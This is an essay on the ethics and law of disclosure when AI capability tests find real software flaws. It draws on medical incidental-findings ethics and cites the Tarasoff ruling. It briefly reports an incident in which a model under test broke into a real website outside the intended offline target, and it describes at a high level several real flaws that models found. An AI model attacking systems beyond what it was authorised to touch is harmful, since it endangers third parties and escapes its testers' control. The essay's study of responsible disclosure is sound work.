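# What AI evaluators owe outsiders when a capability test uncovers a real hazard

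## What incidental hazards are and how model tests produce them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. AI developers run these tests themselves or pay outside specialists to run them. Some tests measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The targets are often real programs, and models are now good enough that they sometimes find a previously unreported flaw in a program people are using. Such a flaw is an incidental hazard, meaning a danger to people outside the test that the evaluator (whoever runs the test) discovers while measuring something else.

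Irregular, a security company that tests models for large AI developers, came across three incidental hazards in 2025. It had built an automated system to study how models behave in adversarial settings and was adding targets closer to the code organisations run in production. The system began to flag flaws that turned out to be real and previously unknown. Irregular writes in *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* that this "wasn't the original goal".

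Two of the flaws were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code on one's own server. In the first, Soft Serve did not strip terminal control codes out of text that users typed in, such as names, so a malicious user could make fake alerts appear. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64494* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, rates this flaw medium, at 4.6 out of 10. The second, more serious flaw was in webhooks, messages that the server sends automatically to a web address chosen by a code repository's administrator when something changes. Soft Serve never checked the address, so an administrator could aim the server at internal services and private networks, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-64522 Detail* (2025), the record in the US National Vulnerability Database. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64522* (2025), an advisory on the same flaw, rates it critical, at 9.1, and the possible results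 include theft of cloud credentials.

The remaining flaw was in QuickJS, a small engine that runs JavaScript inside other programs. It was a "use-after-free", meaning the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, and an attacker may be able to control what that memory then contains. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that browsers, servers and desktop applications all embed JavaScript engines to run untrusted scripts, so one flaw can expose every product that reuses the code.

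Irregular reported all three and worked with the maintainers (the people or companies able to fix a piece of software) to release fixes immediately. When public records of the two Soft Serve flaws appeared on 8 and 10 November 2025, users could already install a repaired version.

### Zero-days, proofs of concept and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers call a flaw of this kind a zero-day, meaning that the software's maintainer does not know about it and so no fix exists. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* describes the danger as attackers using the flaw on live systems before a patch exists. Somebody other than the maintainer may have found the flaw already. An evaluator who found it with a publicly sold model has particular reason to worry, since anyone with an account can point the same model at the same code.

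A proof of concept is an input or program that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. For a JavaScript engine it is a script, and for the Linux kernel it is a short program. The published proof of concept for the Soft Serve webhook flaw is a single command followed by an ordinary upload of code. A maintainer who receives a proof of concept can reproduce the problem in minutes instead of arguing about whether it exists, but an attacker who obtains it can also skip most of the work of exploiting the flaw.

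The usual way to handle a zero-day is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its shorter overview, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, describes the phases of the process. Someone discovers a flaw and reports it to the maintainer, who checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other work, then writes and tests a fix. The parties publish the flaw together with the remedy, and the people who run the software install it. Until publication the flaw is under embargo, which means everyone who knows of it keeps it secret. A leak becomes more likely as more parties share the secret and as they hold it longer. After publication, a machine whose owner has not installed the fix is still open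 to attack, and attackers now know where to look.

### How medicine classifies unexpected findings

Medical researchers have argued for much longer about what to do with discoveries they were not looking for. *Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Wolf, Lawrenz and colleagues, 2008) defines an incidental finding as one that concerns an individual research participant, has potential importance for that person's health or reproduction, and is "beyond the aims of the study". An example is a mass at the base of the lung that shows up in a scan of the colon.

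Two of the three parts apply to model tests if safety is added to health. The part about participants does not, because a person who runs Soft Serve never enrolled in Irregular's test, signed no consent form and had no way of knowing about it. For model tests, then, an incidental finding is one that matters to someone's safety or health but lies outside the study's aims, whether or not that person took part.

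Incidental findings in medicine are common, and most are minor. Wolf and colleagues collected studies in which 13% to 84% of brain scans showed one, but at most 1.2% of participants needed immediate referral to a doctor. They concluded that researchers should expect such findings and decide beforehand how to manage them.

*Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a report by a US advisory body, the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, distinguishes incidental findings that researchers can anticipate from those they cannot. A finding is anticipatable if people already know that the test can produce it, even if it is unlikely. It is unanticipatable if nobody could have foreseen it given the science of the day, as when a newly discovered genetic link reveals a health risk in a sample that a customer sent in earlier. A secondary finding is not the main target of the test, but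 the researcher searches for it on purpose, usually because an expert body recommends doing so. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, for example, advised laboratories that sequence a patient's genes for any clinical reason to check also for variants behind 24 listed traits. The last category, discovery findings, covers the results of tests that look for anything at all, such as whole-body "wellness scans", and these results are not strictly incidental.

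The term "incidental" had generally implied that nobody expected the finding, which the Bioethics Commission thought too narrow for the ethical questions at stake. Genetic tests on families fairly often reveal that a man is not the biological father of the child he is raising. That result lies outside the purpose of the test, but the commissioners thought it would be "disingenuous" to call it unanticipated. Researchers have a duty to plan for findings they can anticipate, weighing the risks and benefits of disclosure in advance. They also need a process for evaluating and managing findings they can't anticipate. An ethics board should review and approve both the plan and the process. The plan need not call for disclosure in every case, and many people argue that researchers should often not disclose misattributed paternity.

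### Where model tests fall on the scale

Tests of hacking ability differ widely in how many real flaws they uncover, depending largely on how much live code the model sees and how freely it may explore that code.

A puzzle program that an evaluator writes from scratch endangers nobody, because nobody else runs it. Planting artificial flaws in a real program can put its users at risk, because the program keeps its original flaws and the test may uncover them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, planted flaws in real programs for its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of 63 planted flaws, as well as 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Every team found at least one real flaw. The maintainers of one affected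 program had independently found and fixed the same flaw, which is a small piece of evidence that different people can discover the same zero-day.

Tests that use old software can expose flaws in current versions too, although they seem safer. Lee and colleagues built their test from 344 flaws that the makers of two browser engines and the Linux kernel had already fixed. A model receives an old version, the type of flaw and the names of the relevant source files, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Old and current versions of a program share a great deal of code, and the model can write any input, so some inputs broke the program in ways unrelated to the target flaw and also broke the newest version. Lee and colleagues traced these to two zero-days in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, and to one flaw in Mozilla's engine that someone else had already reported. One of the V8 flaws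 let an attacker escape the sandbox meant to contain such damage, and Google paid $20,000 for the report. Three flaws is a small yield from six combinations of model and software agent that each worked through all 344 tasks, but runs of *CyberGym* (2025), another benchmark made from past flaws, had also exposed zero-days the year before.

Tests that use current software are almost certain to uncover real flaws. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 13 Android applications in active use, some with more than ten million downloads. It used 495 automatic checks for things that should never happen in a given application, such as one user reading another's files, so it could detect flaws that nobody knew of when the checks were written. Building and running the test uncovered 23 unreported flaws, of which the maintainers have so far validated 12 and patched 7. One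 was in Home Assistant, which can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home. Its Android app accepted location messages from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could send a false location and open the door. Some candidate flaws came to light while the researchers were still building the benchmark, so a hazard can appear before any scored run.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on planted flaws, published flaws and zero-days across 15 real web applications. At the hardest setting, the model gets only a web address and an instruction to find as many flaws as it can. Models found valid flaws that were not on the researchers' list, including a zero-day in the popular project ComfyUI that let an attacker write files wherever they chose.

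Some evaluators have gone on to search for flaws as an end in itself. Google began with Naptime, a framework for measuring what language models could do in vulnerability research. By late 2024 Naptime had become Big Sleep, an agent for finding flaws, and Google Project Zero (2024) announced its first real one, in the database engine SQLite. The developers fixed it the day they heard of it. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* that the company AISLE has since found twelve zero-days in a single release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Flaws found in such searches are not incidental, because finding them is the purpose of the search.

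The three flaws from Irregular's test were anticipatable findings. They were incidental, since they lay outside the test's aims, but there was precedent. DARPA (2024) reported that the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal in August 2024 uncovered one real flaw in SQLite alongside 22 planted ones. Big Sleep's discovery followed within months, and Irregular cites both in its own account. An evaluator who runs this type of test on real code in 2026 can no longer fairly claim surprise at finding a real flaw, as the first evaluator to run one could.

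Evaluators have to plan for finding flaws even though nobody can predict which program will have one or how serious it will be, just as medical researchers have to plan for finding a mass on a kidney without knowing which volunteer will have one. Rare findings count too, because the Commission's criterion is whether people know the finding is possible. A test can also move along the scale while its design stays the same, because the models improve. Between the semifinal and the final of DARPA's contest, the share of planted flaws that the systems found rose from 37% to 86%, and the number of real flaws they found rose from one to 18.

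The commissioners expected many anticipatable findings to become secondary findings, which are deliberately sought, as experts decided they were worth looking for. This has begun to happen in model testing without any expert body. Zhang and colleagues sorted candidate flaws separately from scoring the models and reported the confirmed ones, which amounts to deliberately looking for something other than the score.

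Evaluators will still be unable to anticipate some findings. A crash in a stored test log might look harmless until someone invents a way to use crashes of that type to break into systems, much as a newly discovered genetic link changes the significance of an old blood sample.

### The parties and what each can do

Four parties have a stake when a test exposes a real flaw, and they start out with very unequal knowledge.

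| Party | What it knows at first | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The flaw, how easily the model found it, often a working proof of concept | Confirm the flaw, report it, guard or delete the records |
| Model developer who commissions the test | What the evaluator passes on, plus who can use the model and under what safeguards | Delay release, add safeguards, pay for the reporting work, set terms on what the evaluator may tell others |
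| Maintainer | The code, but not the flaw | Write a fix, warn users |
| Affected parties (people and organisations exposed to the flaw who are not part of the test) | Nothing, often not even that they depend on the software | Install a fix or stop using the program, if they control the machine |

One organisation can have several of these roles. A developer's in-house team is both evaluator and developer, and a company that tests a model on its own product is both evaluator and maintainer. Affected parties are the most varied group. The owner of a Home Assistant system can update the app, but a lodger in the same home has to rely on the owner to do it. CERT/CC adds the role of coordinator, an organisation that can step in when a maintainer doesn't answer or when one flaw affects many products.

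Maintainers are the only ones on the list who can remove the flaw from the software for everyone, and they have little time. Zhang and colleagues note that Mozilla credited a single Anthropic model with finding 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, whereas Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla is a large organisation with paid security staff, but many open-source projects have only a few volunteers.

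Software flaws are the best-documented hazards of this kind, but there are others. A model being tested on biology or chemistry may produce a workable way to make something dangerous, and almost any test may lead a model to reveal private details about a real person. The maintainer's row in the table is usually empty in those cases, because a software patch cannot make a toxin safe or a leaked address private again.

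## Why evaluators may owe something to people outside the test

A person who runs Home Assistant or Soft Serve at home has never dealt with the evaluator who finds a flaw in it. Whether the evaluator owes that person anything depends on why researchers owe anyone a warning. Medical ethicists mostly agree that a researcher who finds a serious, treatable problem in a participant's scan should tell the participant. They disagree about why, and the different reasons would cover different people. Most of the reasons depend on some relationship between the researcher and the participant. The duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice, applies even without one.

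The medical papers are mainly about people who had joined a study or whose data researchers were using. None discusses software, so applying their arguments to a software user extends them.

### Duties that come from a relationship

Miller, Mello and Joffe, in *Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research*, derive researchers' duty to respond to incidental findings from their professional relationship with participants. They reject the view that researchers owe only what the consent form promises, because it would let a researcher keep quiet about a suspected brain tumour if the form didn't mention tumours. They also reject the view that researchers have a doctor's duties, because a researcher who studies healthy volunteers never agreed to act in their best interests.

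On one account, a duty arises when a professional has a relationship with someone who has consented to give them access to private information, and that information reveals a problem outside the purpose of the work. For example, a plumber who goes into a basement to make a repair might see subtle signs of termites. He should tell the owner, because the owner let him in and he can recognise the damage better than the owner can.

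They contrast this with a medical researcher on a train who notices that a stranger has a skin lesion that looks cancerous. They think speaking up would be admirable, but silence would not wrong the stranger. They cite a survey in four European countries in which only about a third of respondents would approve of speaking up in a very similar case. In their view, noticing a stranger's problem creates no duty unless the danger is grave and urgent enough to call for rescue.

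A software user is closer to the train passenger than to the homeowner, because an evaluator usually tests a copy of the program on its own machines and learns nothing private about the people who use it. A company that lets an evaluator inspect its unpublished code is more like the homeowner. Because the company consented to the inspection, the evaluator should tell it about a serious flaw even if the contract was about something else, but this argument doesn't extend that duty to the company's customers.

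Graham, Hallowell and colleagues (2021), in *Taking it to the bank*, doubt that the argument works even for participants. A lawyer negotiating for one client may learn something that would help another, and has the access and expertise to see its value, yet has no duty to pass it on. They think the plumber has a duty only because the homeowner has entrusted him with some care of the house. If the owner had told him to look only at the pipes, they say, he would have no obligation to report the termites. That verdict is debatable, since most owners would be furious if he noticed them and kept quiet. But the lawyer example shows that access and skill alone don't create a duty.

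A rival account is based on entrustment. Richardson and Belsky (2004), in *The Ancillary-Care Responsibilities of Medical Researchers*, hold that researchers owe participants less than a doctor owes patients but more than the study protocol requires. This extra help, called ancillary care, includes responding to incidental findings. Participants waive some of their rights when they let researchers scan their brains or take their blood, and by accepting the waiver, researchers take on some responsibility for whatever these procedures reveal. Richardson compares this to borrowing a friend's car, which brings a loosely defined responsibility to look after it.

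The permissions a participant grants set the scope of the duty. Its strength depends on how vulnerable and dependent the participant is, how closely the researcher and participant have dealt with each other, how much gratitude the researcher owes, and how burdensome the help would be. Miller and colleagues object that research doesn't aim to improve participants' health, so it is odd to say that participants entrust their health to it.

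Software users have waived no rights in the evaluator's favour, so the entrustment account gives no basis for a duty to them. In the closest published case, which Graham and colleagues examine, researchers use stored medical data and never meet the people it came from. They argue that entrustment is much weaker there because the researcher cannot judge how vulnerable a contributor is, the two have had no dealings, and the contributor agreed to future uses that nobody could yet describe. Richardson and Cho (2012) had earlier argued the opposite, that a chain of special responsibilities can link people who never interact directly.

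Even if that is right, the chain has to begin with a permission. A biobank contributor gave permission, but someone whose phone runs a flawed app did not, at least when the evaluator tested its own copy of the app. An evaluator who tests a live service and sees customers' records is in a different position, because the customers gave those records to the company and the company gave the evaluator access.

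The argument from reciprocity is no stronger. Judy Illes, a neuroethicist, and her colleagues argue that researchers should help participants in return for their help. Wolf, Paradise and Caga-anan, in *The Law of Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research*, list this among the reasons for a duty, along with respect for participants' right to information about themselves. The idea also has support among practitioners. It came up prominently when Bunnik, van Bodegom and colleagues (2017) interviewed 20 people in the Netherlands, most of them involved in imaging research, screening or biobanks, for *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings*.

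But a return gift can take many forms. Graham and colleagues point out that a statement of gratitude, or the general progress of medicine, might be enough. A program's users have given the evaluator nothing that calls for a return, but its maintainers arguably have, since an evaluator who uses a free program as a test target benefits from years of their work. They published the code for everyone and not as a favour to evaluators, so the debt is loose, and an evaluator could repay it with money or a suggested fix as well as with a report.

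The last of these grounds is distributive justice, which concerns what a society owes its members. In *A Just Standard*, Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu (2021) start from the premise that a state owes its citizens basic health care. A state may not authorise its agents to act against that duty, and these agents include researchers who work for the state or on its grants. Basic care includes telling people about a clearly significant finding, because they need the information to seek treatment they are entitled to. It does not include disclosing findings of unknown significance, so researchers need not do so.

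This argument is based on citizenship, so it could in principle protect people who never joined a study. It could apply to a government institute that tests models, or to a university group with public money. The first premise is the difficulty, because rich countries broadly accept a right to basic health care but have not reached a comparable agreement that a state owes its citizens secure software. The argument also leaves out privately funded evaluators, and users in other countries who are exposed to the same flaw.

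### Easy rescue and Nix's objection

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known example of the duty of easy rescue in 1972. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a death. Jeremy Bentham had given three examples a century and a half earlier: a man with water at hand only laughs when a woman's headdress catches fire, a bystander will not turn the head of a drunk man lying face down in a puddle, and someone who knows a room is strewn with gunpowder lets another man carry a lit candle into it. The gunpowder case is closest to an evaluator's, because a warning is all the rescue requires.

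*Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* (Koplin, Savulescu and Vears, 2020) defends a moderate version of the duty to rescue. The duty applies when the burden on the rescuer is small enough to bear and the expected benefit to others (the size of the benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it) is large relative to that burden. An institution can bear a burden that does not seriously jeopardise its main purpose. Rescuers can also meet the duty indirectly, for example by calling an ambulance for a hit-and-run victim.

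They acknowledge that this duty extends to everyone, including people outside the study. They imagine a stranger who downloads his genetic data from an ancestry service and asks a researcher to check it. They say the researcher ought to help if she could provide life-saving information at negligible cost. Participants still have the stronger claim in practice, partly because screening everybody would cost much more and partly because researchers may owe participants something in return.

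Two of their other examples rebut excuses that an evaluator might offer. In one, a lifeguard is too tired to save a drowning child, so a beachgoer ought to do it, even though the lifeguard had the greater responsibility. Likewise, the maintainer's responsibility for finding flaws doesn't excuse an evaluator who keeps quiet about them. In the other, a walker comes across the tenth drowning toddler in ten days and must save that one too, as long as the rescues remain bearable. Evaluators can face similarly repeated demands, because some tests turn up dozens of flaws.

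Nix (2026), in *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, argues that rescue is the wrong model even for the people being scanned. Nix, a hospital doctor, is replying to a companion paper by Koplin, Turner and Savulescu, which argued that researchers should look for serious findings in brain scans as well as disclose them. Nix observes that in the classic examples, the rescue is almost certain to demand little of the rescuer, to burden the endangered person little and to help that person. Nix considers all three conditions necessary and argues that findings in brain scans often fail to meet them.

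The radiographers who take research scans aren't trained to diagnose what they see. Radiologists are, but they often work without clinical histories or high-resolution images, and a UK Biobank study found that they raise many false alarms. Reducing these would cost more than most studies can afford. False alarms are also the main burden on participants, because they can lead to anxiety, needless tests and trouble with insurance. Researchers can't tell in advance which findings will prove false.

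Even a true finding may not help. In one study of 98 patients with a type of brain cyst that was causing no symptoms, 93 had not needed surgery after ten years. With some malformed blood vessels, specialists do not know whether it is better to operate or wait.

Koplin and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that we have a duty to help only when the help is certain to work. In their genomics paper, a person is being swept down a river, and a passer-by could throw a life preserver that has a 50% chance of reaching them. The passer-by plainly ought to throw it. Philosophers choose examples with certain outcomes because those are easy to judge, which is no reason to think the duty disappears when the outcome is in doubt.

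The reply is less convincing about the burden on the person helped. A false alarm can harm a healthy volunteer, whereas a life preserver that misses does the swimmer no harm. Koplin and colleagues can subtract that harm from the expected benefit, and they accept that reporting some genetic findings might do more harm than good. But then the duty applies only after someone has weighed the harms against the benefits, and Nix's main complaint is that invoking rescue does not do that weighing.

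Nix also expects them to answer that doubtful conditions should come off the list of things to report, and objects that the few patients whose cysts do grow would lose out. So the principle is clear when help is easy, safe and likely to work. In other cases, researchers have to do a calculation, often without the numbers they need.

### How far rescue reaches a software user

A serious software flaw often meets Nix's conditions better than a shadow on a brain scan does. The webhook flaw in Soft Serve, for example, could give an attacker cloud credentials. An evaluator who already has a proof of concept can send the maintainer a short private report, which takes very little work compared with the test. Reporting takes more work when the evaluator has only a pile of unexplained crashes that someone must sort. Even that is unlikely to jeopardise a large AI company's main purpose, but it could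 jeopardise a small university group's.

A participant in a medical study who is told about a cyst has to follow it up, but is also the person in danger. An evaluator usually warns the maintainer in order to protect the user. The user only has to install an update, while the maintainer has to investigate, and a false report wastes the time of someone who may never have been in danger. Nix's conditions do not cover the maintainer, since they mention only the rescuer and the rescued. Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu raise the equivalent problem for hospitals, where following up doubtful scans can delay tests for other patients.

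The second condition also favours a private report over a public warning. If the evaluator publishes before a fix exists, users may be worse off than if it had said nothing.

A proof of concept removes much of the doubt about whether the flaw is real. Evaluators still can't be sure whether anyone would have exploited it, whether the maintainer will repair it, or whether users will install the repair. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Android apps, maintainers left some flaws unpatched even after confirming them. Some flaws, like the cysts, are real but unlikely ever to hurt anyone.

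Nix's strict version of the duty covers a grave flaw that the evaluator can demonstrate and a responsive maintainer can fix. It probably doesn't cover the lesser Soft Serve flaw, which let a malicious user fake alerts. Under Koplin and colleagues' weighing version, the evaluator should report that flaw too, because one message could protect every installation of the program and takes almost no effort. Disclosing a finding from a brain scan, by contrast, helps one participant and perhaps a few relatives. The weighing version is more plausible, but the strict one helps identify cases in which an evaluator has no good excuse for staying silent.

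A duty to rescue does not require the evaluator to keep working on the problem until it is solved. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should explain what follow-up might help and give a referral when that takes little effort, but need not provide non-emergency follow-up treatment themselves. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should pass on what it already knows about the cause, but need not write the patch.

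### Finding a hazard and creating one

All the rescue examples involve bystanders. The walker did not push the child into the pond, and the man who knew about the gunpowder did not scatter it. An evaluator who notices a mistake that a programmer made years ago is in much the same position, except that the evaluator chose to look where such mistakes are common.

The comparison with incidental findings in medical research fails when the test produces a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something harmful, such as stealing credentials. The test has then created a new tool for using an existing flaw, whereas scanning a tumour does not make it more dangerous. The evaluator is more like someone who notices that a neighbour's lock is faulty and then cuts a key that opens it. The key harms nobody while it stays in a drawer, but the person who cut it has to make sure it stays there.

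If evaluators make the tool, the duty not to endanger others applies, and this is usually thought stricter than the duty to help them. A rescuer may stop helping when the sacrifice becomes too great, but expense does not excuse an evaluator for storing exploits unsafely. If safe storage is too expensive, the evaluator should stop making them.

If anyone with a cheap subscription can get the same exploit from the same model, the evaluator's copy adds little danger. One could fairly argue that the real danger is then the maintainer's mistake, and that the exploit only saves an attacker some time. That argument is much weaker if an unreleased model needed many attempts to produce the exploit, because the evaluator may then hold the only copy.

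Another objection is that maintainers need a demonstration of the flaw, so building one helps protect the people exposed to it. This justifies building only as much as the maintainer needs. A script that crashes a browser's JavaScript engine may be enough to prove a flaw, and one that goes on to take over the computer is far more dangerous to keep. An evaluator may still want the full exploit to measure the model, but that doesn't help the people exposed to the flaw.

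The difference between finding a hazard and creating one is a matter of degree. Even a log entry that names the faulty function would help an attacker who stole it. The more of an attacker's work the evaluator has done, the less it resembles a bystander and the more care it owes to people a leak would harm.

### The legal duty to warn outsiders

US common law makes a similar distinction. It generally does not require anyone to rescue a stranger, however easy the rescue would be, but it does require people to take reasonable care that their own conduct does not injure others. The Supreme Court of California made an exception to the no-rescue rule in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the nearest clinical precedent for a duty to warn outsiders.

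Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff on 27 October 1969. According to her parents, he had told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at a University of California hospital, that he intended to kill a young woman Moore could easily have identified as Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. They detained him briefly, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him, and no one warned Tarasoff or her parents.

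The judges held that the therapists could owe her a duty even though she was never their patient. When a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save.

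The ruling is narrower than is often assumed. The judges were deciding only whether the parents could bring a claim, and they did not find the therapists negligent. They based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police also knew about the threat but had no such relationship with Poddar, so they owed Tarasoff no duty. The therapists were immune from liability for failing to confine him because they were public employees. The judges left open whether foreseeable harm could create a duty without a special relationship.

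Wolf, Paradise and Caga-anan connect the case with incidental findings, but they set it aside because their main concern is the researcher's duty to warn participants. They describe two later cases in which courts found that researchers had such duties. In one, researchers were studying ways to reduce lead paint in rented homes, and children in the study turned out to have raised levels of lead in their blood. Maryland's highest court held that such research can create a special relationship, even though the researchers had not directly caused the exposure. In the other, a hospital was studying former patients it had treated with X-rays, and a federal court in Illinois held that the doctor running the study had a duty to warn them about tumours. Both cases involved participants or former patients, so neither supports a duty to strangers.

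Applying *Tarasoff* to model evaluators goes further than any of these authors do, and the case fits poorly when an evaluator has only found a flaw. Such an evaluator has no relationship with the users or with a future attacker, who may not exist, so legally it resembles the campus police more than the therapist. Tarasoff was also one identifiable person, whereas a program's users may be thousands of strangers. The majority's tolerance of unnecessary warnings does not carry over to public announcements either, because publicly describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, whereas a call to Tarasoff's parents would not have helped Poddar.

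*Pate v. Threlkel*, another case that Wolf, Paradise and Caga-anan discuss, suggests how a duty to outsiders might work in practice. The daughter of a patient with hereditary thyroid cancer sued because nobody had told her mother that the children might inherit it. The Florida Supreme Court held that the doctor's duty could extend to the children, but that the doctor could fulfil it by warning the mother, who could then tell them. A private report to a maintainer similarly protects users through the person best placed to reach them, although the evaluator never had a relationship like the doctor's with either the maintainer or the users.

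Building an exploit changes an evaluator's legal position as well as their moral one. The *Tarasoff* judges restated the general principle that people owe a duty of care to anyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers, even without a special relationship. If an evaluator loses an exploit through careless storage and attackers use it to harm users, those users could try to rely on this principle. The evaluator would answer that the attackers did the harm, and that the law rarely makes one person responsible for controlling another. Users would have a harder legal case against an evaluator who found the flaw, built nothing and told nobody, although under the duty of easy rescue that silence would be morally wrong if the danger was grave and reporting it would have required little sacrifice.

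## Permission and confidentiality: what to settle before the test

Medical researchers settle many questions about incidental findings when they ask for consent, before they scan anyone. Wolf and colleagues recommend telling volunteers that a study may turn up something unexpected, with examples and, where figures exist, the odds. Before they sign, volunteers should also know what the team will do with a suspicious result, including whether an outside specialist may look at it.

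Volunteers can also decline to hear findings. Researchers should ask which kinds of finding a person wants to hear about, or explain what they plan to disclose and let the person object. Some people would rather not learn of a serious, untreatable genetic risk, and Wolf and colleagues accept a right not to know. They hesitate only when the finding is grave and treatable. The researcher may then check that the person still wants to refuse important medical information, without revealing what it is. But asking that question would probably reveal much of the answer.

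### Silence as a clean bill of health

Researchers should also explain during the consent process that a research scan is a poor substitute for a diagnostic one. Otherwise, volunteers may assume that researchers would notice and mention any medical problem in the part of the body they scanned, and so take silence as a "clean bill of health". Wolf and colleagues call this assumption a new form of the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that an experimental treatment will benefit the people who try it in a study.

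A published model test that mentions no flaws in a program is only weak evidence that the program is secure. The evaluator may have scored the model only on planted flaws and never checked the rest of its output, or may have found a real flaw and be keeping it secret until a fix is ready. Most users will never hear of the test, but it could mislead a company's security staff who are deciding whether to buy the program. They may read that a powerful model spent hours attacking it and take the absence of reported flaws as a good sign.

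The second possibility makes silence more misleading than it is in medicine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on the company's programme for finding flaws with its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 flaws rated high or critical and had yet to tell them about another 827 confirmed ones. Only 65 had public advisories. Anyone judging those projects by their advisories would have missed about 95% of the serious flaws that Anthropic knew of. Anthropic was looking for flaws, but an evaluator who finds one by accident has to keep the same silence.

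Evaluators can correct the impression by stating in the published results what they asked the model to find and whether anyone checked its other output. To avoid pointing attackers to an unrepaired flaw, they can include the same sentence in every publication, even when no flaw is awaiting repair: "We report real flaws privately and do not comment on unrepaired ones."

### Why users' consent cannot be the basis

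The rest of the medical procedure does not apply to capability tests. An evaluator cannot ask a program's users whether they want to hear about flaws, because it doesn't know who they are, and for free software the maintainer often doesn't know either. Even if some users could be found and said no, they could not decide for the others, who run the same code and need the same fix.

The evaluator can ask the maintainer whether it wants to receive reports of flaws, but the maintainer cannot waive the users' interest in a repair. Suppose a small software company replies that it does not accept security reports. It is free to ignore them, but its customers are still exposed and have not agreed to that risk. The closest medical equivalent is when researchers offer a parent findings about a child. However, parents have a duty to look after the child, while a company may have a commercial reason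 to keep a flaw quiet.

Two big AI developers already have policies for taking a report further when a maintainer doesn't respond or consent. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. It allows OpenAI to go to a government agency or the public without the maintainer's consent, for instance if the maintainer is unlikely to act. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* provides for taking an unanswered report to an outside coordinator.

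Maintainers have a legitimate say in how reports reach them. Some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches. That request is reasonable, and an evaluator can agree to it without agreeing to keep a flaw secret permanently.

### Whose permission the test needs

The law requires other permissions. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime in many circumstances to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. So the evaluator first has to establish who controls each machine the model will access.

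Open-source code on the evaluator's own machine is the simplest case. The licence lets anyone run and study the code, so the evaluator doesn't need the maintainer's permission. But many programs contact outside servers, for updates or to fetch other software. A model that follows such a connection has left the evaluator's machine, and the open-source licence doesn't permit attacks on those servers.

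An evaluator can also run a purchased copy of a closed-source product on its own machine, where the main obstacle is usually the licence. Many licences forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates from the finished product. A model searching for flaws without the source code will routinely do this, and the vendor could sue for breach of contract. US copyright law separately forbids breaking the technical locks on software. There is an exemption for good-faith security research, but it does not by itself release an evaluator from a promise in a licence. Anthropic's policy covers closed-source software only where the company has "appropriate authorization" for the research. Requiring authorisation is safe, but it lets vendors keep their products out of tests. The authorisation may also come with a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator should check what that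 agreement would allow if the vendor did not co-operate.

An evaluator who buys a device, such as a router or an electronic lock, can take the hardware apart. But the software inside is usually still licensed, and many devices depend on the manufacturer's servers. The owner of a lock can let a model attack it on a workbench, but needs the manufacturer's permission before the model attacks the server that sends the unlock command.

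Testing a live service always requires the operator's permission, preferably in writing. Being able to open an account is not enough. Federal prosecutors can charge someone who is allowed to use one account on a shared service but gets into another person's, and a model looking for access flaws will try to do that. Some operators publish standing permission for security testing, with a list of allowed targets and methods. An evaluator should check that this permission covers automated agents, which can send far more traffic than a human tester, and that the company hosting the service does not prohibit such testing.

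Permission to attack a simulated target does not cover a real one with the same name. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by Irregular in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain. Irregular had meant to keep the test offline, but a configuration mistake left it connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

### What the Justice Department's policy protects

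In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to prosecute good-faith security research. The department's manual section on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, *9-48.000*, requires the researcher to access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw, to work in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use the results "primarily" to make that class of machine or service, or its users, safer. The department also won't bring charges merely because someone broke a public website's terms of service. If the owner later withdraws permission clearly, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the researcher has received and understood, the department treats any further access as unauthorised.

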